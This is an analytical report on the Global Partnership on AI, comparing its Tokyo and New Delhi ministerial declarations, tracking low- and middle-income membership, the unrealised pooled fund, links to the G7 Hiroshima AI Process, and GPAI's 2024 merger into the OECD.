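Ministers were more enthusiastic about these priorities in speech than in the declarations. Outlook India's *Member Nations Unanimously Adopt New Delhi Declaration in Global Partnership on AI* (2023) reports that, after the adoption in December 2023, Chandrasekhar said GPAI would focus on including countries from the Global South and on making AI's benefits and platforms available to everyone in the world. Yoshida, the Japanese vice-minister, told the July 2024 summit that Japan supported India's work on the Global South as GPAI's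 chair. The Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, through which Japan and the rest of the G7 were courting other governments, already included more countries than GPAI; Yoshida said it had grown to 53.

One decision in New Delhi gave a poorer country more influence. Senegal, GPAI's only African member, gained a seat on the Steering Committee just over a year after joining. The seat mattered only briefly, because the 2024 merger introduced new governing bodies.

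### Who joined

On membership, only the New Delhi Declaration gives particular attention to poorer countries. In paragraph 6 of the Tokyo text, ministers welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye, and in paragraph 12 they invited other countries to work with them to protect and promote GPAI's shared values, without mentioning income. In New Delhi they had no new members to welcome and issued no invitation, but in paragraph 14 they "reaffirmed" a commitment to a diverse membership, "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries", although the Tokyo Declaration contains no such commitment. New members would still have to share GPAI's values.

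Readers can check the focus on poorer countries against the World Bank's income classes, which ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026) reproduces. Only one member changed class over the period. Costa Rica moved from upper-middle to high income in July 2025, according to the World Bank's *Understanding country income* (2025). The table leaves out the EU.

| Income class | Before the Tokyo admissions, 2022 | New Delhi, December 2023 | After the merger, July 2024 | February 2026 |
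|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21 | 21 | 35 | 38 |
| Upper-middle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Lower-middle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All member countries | 24 | 28 | 44 | 46 |
| Low and middle-income share | 13% | 25% | 20% | 17% |

All four countries that ministers welcomed in Tokyo were middle-income, and their arrival doubled the share of middle-income countries among GPAI's members. That share fell after ministers made poorer countries a priority in New Delhi. Of the 18 countries that have joined since then, only Colombia and Costa Rica were middle-income at the time, and GPAI has never had a low-income member.

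Most of this fall is a side effect of the merger, which brought in the 16 OECD countries that did not yet belong to GPAI. Ministers did not choose those countries for their income. The countries GPAI has admitted since are a fairer test. These are Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income, which joined in February 2026. Saudi Arabia is GPAI's only Arab member, so its admission serves the broader aim of diversity, but GPAI has not delivered what its ministers promised on low and middle-income countries.

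The wording on poorer countries has also become less specific. In July 2024, GPAI's ministers repeated the "particular focus" on low and middle-income countries. When the OECD (2024) announced the merger that month, it wrote of welcoming new members "including developing and emerging economies", and ministers used the same phrase in Belgrade. The Council's summary of February 2026 refers only to a "diversity of national and regional perspectives".

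GPAI's entry conditions may be part of the problem. According to *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a page on the OECD's AI website, an applicant must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. It also pays €20,000 a year. Few governments would find the fee prohibitive, but a country with a handful of AI specialists may struggle to spare any of them. Existing members decide by consensus, so a single objection can keep an applicant out. GPAI does not publish applications, so it is hard to tell whether poorer countries have failed to get in or have not tried.

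African governments are willing to join AI organisations other than GPAI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body backed by China, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Ten of them were African, whereas GPAI had only one African member, Senegal, after six years. Brazil and Serbia, both members of GPAI, also signed. Some of the signatories may care more about good relations with China than about AI.

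## What carried over: values, experts, money and ties to the OECD

In New Delhi, ministers dropped most of the Tokyo Declaration's priorities but kept much of the surrounding wording. The paragraphs thanking the chairs match most closely. Ministers appreciated "the progress and achievements under the leadership of France" in paragraph 5 of the Tokyo Declaration, and acknowledged "the noteworthy progress and achievements under the leadership of Japan" in paragraph 4 of the New Delhi one. Both paragraphs then name the Incoming and Outgoing Support Chairs, in that order, and mention efforts to strengthen GPAI as a multistakeholder initiative.

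The table pairs the clauses that recur, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Clause | Tokyo Declaration | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | "Reaffirm our commitment" (2) | "Reiterate our unwavering commitment" (2) |
| Thanks to the three chairs | "progress and achievements under the leadership of France" (5) | "noteworthy progress and achievements under the leadership of Japan" (4) |
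| Praise of the experts | "Welcome" their contributions, projects and annual report (8) | "applaud the contributions" to GPAI projects (5) |
| Governments and experts | "encourage Members to work closely with MEG Experts" (11) | "foster enhanced Member-Expert collaboration" (10) |
| Publicity | "help raise GPAI's visibility" (8) | "increase the visibility of GPAI" (10) |
| The next chair's plans | "support the intention of Japan, Lead Chair for 2023" (13) | "support the intention of India, as Lead Chair for 2024" (7) |
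| Other bodies | "further engagement with other relevant international fora" (12) | The same words, then the G20, G7, OECD, UNESCO and other UN bodies by name (13) |

Whoever drafted the New Delhi text clearly had the Tokyo one to hand, so it is less likely that the Tokyo sentence on misuse is missing because India started from scratch. The Secretariat may still have supplied the stock paragraphs and India written the rest.

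Ministers continued to thank the chairs after GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. In GPAI's Belgrade declaration of December 2024, they commended "the noteworthy progress and achievements under the leadership of India". Members also compare new drafts with old ones. GPAI (2025) records that one member in Belgrade wanted to delete "we" from the start of each sentence, partly to match earlier declarations, although the New Delhi Declaration starts nearly every paragraph with "we".

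### The opening commitments

The Tokyo ministers set out their values in two paragraphs. They reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles in the first and committed in the second to human-centred values and democracy, as the basis of an "inclusive, development-oriented, sustainable and peaceful society". The New Delhi ministers set out theirs in one paragraph. They kept dignity, well-being, democratic values and human-centred AI, left out the reference to a peaceful society, and added human rights, personal data protection, intellectual property, privacy, security and innovation.

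Ministers had already accepted most of these additions in Tokyo without listing them, because the Terms of Reference that GPAI approved there include the text of the 2019 principles in an annex. Those principles cover human rights, privacy, data protection, security and innovation. Only intellectual property is missing from the annex, and the New Delhi ministers promised to protect only "applicable" rights. This leaves each country free to decide, for example, whether developers need permission to train a model on copyrighted books.

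The wording on democracy became slightly weaker. The Tokyo ministers promised to protect and promote democracy, while those in New Delhi described the OECD's principles as "rooted in democratic values and human rights". The change may just result from condensing two paragraphs into one.

The commitment to the OECD AI Principles has lasted better than any other clause. In July 2024, ministers also mentioned UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. When someone suggested mentioning it again in Belgrade, the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned" on this, and the declaration omitted it but kept the OECD AI Principles. In February 2026, GPAI's Council still described the Principles as the basis of its mission.

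### Experts, and India's five aims

Ministers praised the experts more warmly in New Delhi than in Tokyo, but in less detail. In Tokyo they welcomed the experts' annual report and took note of their recommendations, neither of which appears in the New Delhi text.

Tokyo's paragraph 11 also called for "greater alignment" between governments and the wider AI community. According to *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, the two sides had never agreed on GPAI's purpose. The experts expected to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted governments to make policy elsewhere and GPAI to supply practical tools. In Brookings' view, this frustrated the experts and led to few useful outputs.

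In 2023 the two sides at least met more often, at the town hall on generative AI, the Montreal workshop and several working group meetings that India organised. Martinez wrote in GPAI's annual report that the workshop took place because the experts and their support centres "fought hard for it". In paragraph 10 of the New Delhi Declaration, ministers commended India, the Secretariat, the support centres and the Executive Council for such efforts, but not the experts.

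That paragraph was one of India's. Two months before the summit, Kavita Bhatia of India's IT ministry described the country's plans for GPAI in the session transcribed by Digital Watch. She listed five aims:

- closer collaboration between members and experts
- an independent identity for GPAI
- more publicity for its outputs, and more use of them
- a wider membership, with different "national and regional views and experience"
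- equitable access to computing, data, algorithms and software

All five aims appear in the declaration, in paragraphs 10, 13, 11, 14 and 7, some in nearly the same words. Bhatia may have been working from a draft that other members had already seen, but India chose to present these aims as its own. India's influence is therefore much easier to establish here than in the paragraph on generative AI, where the wording resembles the G7's.

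Publicity mattered to Japan too. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who co-chaired GPAI's Steering Committee, said in the same session that members had seen publicity as one of GPAI's weaknesses. One of Japan's remedies was to have ministers issue a declaration.

### What became of the pooled fund

In paragraph 7 of the Tokyo Declaration, ministers said they hoped the new Terms of Reference would "pave the way for a financial mechanism for project funding", and they encouraged members to help pay for the Secretariat and a "proposed pooled fund for GPAI projects".

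GPAI needed such a fund because France and Canada had been providing the basic budget for projects through the centres in Paris and Montreal. Other governments could hardly contribute because, as Brookings explains, it is nearly impossible for one government to give money to another's centre. Paying an international organisation is easier, so the Terms of Reference let members make voluntary contributions to a common pool of "seed funding", which the Secretariat at the OECD would administer. The Executive Council would approve a rolling three-year budget for it.

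But the fund could not open until the Executive Council had written governance procedures for it, a condition that appears in the Terms of Reference almost every time the money is mentioned. Eleven months later, Paic, the head of the Secretariat, still spoke of the pool's contribution as something to come, telling the October 2023 session that France and Canada's funding was "going to be complemented now" by it.

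In New Delhi, ministers promised to support the "sustainability" of GPAI's projects through the "adoption" of relevant ones, depending on each country's circumstances and priorities. They did not mention a fund. The word "sustainability" comes from the Tokyo paragraph, where it appeared alongside funding for GPAI. By "adoption", ministers presumably meant that governments would use the experts' results or take over projects themselves. That could keep a good project going, but it does not pay for the research that comes first, and a government can decide that a project does not suit its priorities.

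The fund seems never to have opened. GPAI's concept note of June 2024 sets out the merged partnership's finances in some detail but does not mention it. Members can still make voluntary contributions to specific projects, but each country with an expert centre pays for its own centre. The centres also run what the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* calls "GPAI Associated Projects". Under the concept note, work outside the official programme gets nothing from the partnership's budget. Project funding therefore still depends heavily on a few governments, as it did before Tokyo, though Japan has now joined France and Canada among them.

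### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan chaired the G7 the same year it led GPAI. Iida said Japan had put AI on the G7's agenda partly to connect GPAI's work with other international efforts.

The main result was the Hiroshima AI Process. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group to discuss generative AI by the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that possible topics included governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. By 30 October, the process had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 leaders (2023) called on developers to commit to the code and promised to review both documents as the technology changed. They also wanted ministers to complete a broader policy framework by the end of the year, again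 with GPAI and the OECD.

GPAI's experts answered the G7's call for practical projects quickly, perhaps too quickly. Martinez said they looked at the G7's concerns and realised they were "already working on absolutely all of the points". Their annual report gives 18 as both the number of "solutions" to ten areas of concern and the total number of projects the experts delivered in 2023. This suggests they mostly matched existing work to the G7's list, which is a reasonable start but adds little.

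The Tokyo centre was a more substantial response. According to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025), Japan proposed it after the G7's October statement, to support research in line with the new principles and provide evidence for policy on generative AI. But Iida had described the plan earlier that month, so it predated the statement, though he too linked it to the Hiroshima process. Ministers approved the centre in New Delhi, and it opened on 1 July 2024 inside a Japanese government research institute.

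In May 2025 the centre held a workshop for more than 170 people from 41 countries. One group proposed mapping in detail how the Hiroshima documents, the OECD AI Principles, and American and European frameworks overlap, because people applying them struggle to see where they agree or conflict. By February 2026, GPAI's Council was planning to improve the system developers use to report how they follow the Hiroshima code. GPAI's link with the Hiroshima process has lasted longer than most of what ministers promised in New Delhi.

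In paragraph 12 of the New Delhi Declaration, ministers acknowledged GPAI's contribution to three 2023 texts: the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima process, the Bletchley Declaration and the G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration. The first claim is fair, since GPAI took part in the Hiroshima process and G7 leaders named it in their statement. Ministers did not explain what GPAI had contributed to the other two texts, and may have been referring only to the many GPAI members that helped negotiate them.

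### The pledge of independence

In Tokyo, ministers described a division of labour in which the OECD would work on policy and GPAI would test ideas in practice. They thanked the OECD for its support and noted that its new Working Party on AI Governance, a committee of government officials, "complements GPAI's project-based approach".

In New Delhi a year later, the ministers did not mention the working party or thank the OECD. They dedicated themselves to GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to making it a "nodal initiative", or hub, for global cooperation on AI. In the same paragraph of the declaration, they mentioned the OECD only as one of several bodies with which GPAI should engage.

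Bhatia had been more ambitious in October. India wanted GPAI to become the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, as the World Health Organization is for health. GPAI was far from that role because its Secretariat sat inside another organisation and its rules discouraged work on high-level norms. The wish for independence was older than India's chairmanship. Brookings writes that Canada and France had originally envisioned an independent institution led by them, while the United States supported hosting GPAI at the OECD.

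The pledge came at an awkward time. Members had tried and failed during 2023 to negotiate a new agreement on hosting the Secretariat at the OECD, and had settled for a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. At the New Delhi summit, ministers also welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future structure. The declaration calls GPAI a hub but mentions none of this.

### The merger of 2024

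The working group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. It offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its existing structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. On 7 March the Executive Council chose the second.

The first option was closer to the New Delhi pledge, and GPAI's concept note does not say why members rejected it. The note's main reasons for combining are lower costs and less duplication. GPAI and the OECD each had a secretariat for AI, a body of government representatives and a network of experts. GPAI's experts had a working group on data governance, for example, and the OECD's had one on AI data and privacy.

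Members had been paying €54,000 a year towards GPAI's Secretariat. After the merger, the OECD's core budget would provide most of the money, and only members outside the OECD would pay a separate fee, initially €20,000 a year. With six such members at the time, these fees would total €120,000 a year. The concept note does not estimate how much the merger would save overall.

Brookings also thought the merger would give GPAI a steadier budget and a clearer mission. It estimated that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. At €54,000 each, GPAI's 29 members would have raised less than €1.6 million for the Secretariat. That excludes the centres in Paris and Montreal, which France and Canada funded separately, but real independence would still have been expensive.

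The final approval was hurried. The Executive Council agreed the concept note on 26 June, and ministers had until 28 June to object in writing, two days before the hosting arrangement expired. They normally had two weeks, although the Lead Chair could shorten this period. Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July, and India's Press Information Bureau presented the consensus as proof of the country's leadership on AI.

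### Whether ministers kept the pledge

In paragraph 6 of their July 2024 declaration, ministers recalled the New Delhi text, "where we stated our dedication" to GPAI's unique and independent identity. They then "reaffirmed" their commitment to a diverse membership, but not to independence. In Belgrade five months later, they called GPAI "unique, diverse and inclusive", dropping the word "independent".

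The argument that they kept the pledge in another form rests on members' equal standing. All members, inside or outside the OECD, have the same say in the partnership's work, and their citizens were to become eligible for jobs in its Secretariat. Decisions now require consensus instead of the two-thirds majority GPAI had needed, so India can block decisions on which it could previously have been outvoted. The concept note also lists keeping GPAI's identity and brand first among members' priorities, and one member, unnamed in the note, secured extra wording on equality and control of the budget.

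These provisions protect the members' equality with one another, not GPAI's independence. GPAI follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's. Its publications once carried a disclaimer separating it from the OECD, but now carry both logos.

Ministers therefore reversed the pledge as ordinarily understood, but they gave up less than the word "independent" suggests. GPAI already relied on the OECD for its Secretariat in 2023, and its non-OECD members gained an equal voice in a larger programme of work in return for the merger. The Tokyo Declaration, with its modest remark about the OECD's working party, proved a better guide to GPAI's future than the New Delhi Declaration.

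### How the partnership runs in 2026

Ministers still meet as the Council, but a Plenary of all members now makes most decisions. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* describes the Plenary as the primary working body. The Plenary meets twice a year, approves the work programme and policy papers, and decides on new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings but cannot make decisions. Businesses, unions and civil society take part in the Plenary without a vote.

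The Multistakeholder Experts Group no longer exists separately. Its roughly 150 members and the OECD's network now form a single community of more than 500 specialists. Governments or the Secretariat can add specialists, who serve no fixed term.

Co-chairs have replaced the rotation of three chairs whom ministers thanked in Tokyo and New Delhi. India and Slovakia were to share the Plenary's chair in late 2024, Serbia and Slovakia became co-chairs for 2025, and Singapore and Korea chaired the Council in February 2026. Each pair has one OECD member and one non-member. The concept note required this balance only for the transition, so members seem to have chosen to keep it.

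The annual declaration has not carried over as well. The concept note envisaged one at each yearly Council meeting, and in Belgrade ministers agreed to meet next in Bratislava at the end of 2025. The OECD's list of Council declarations has none later than Belgrade's.
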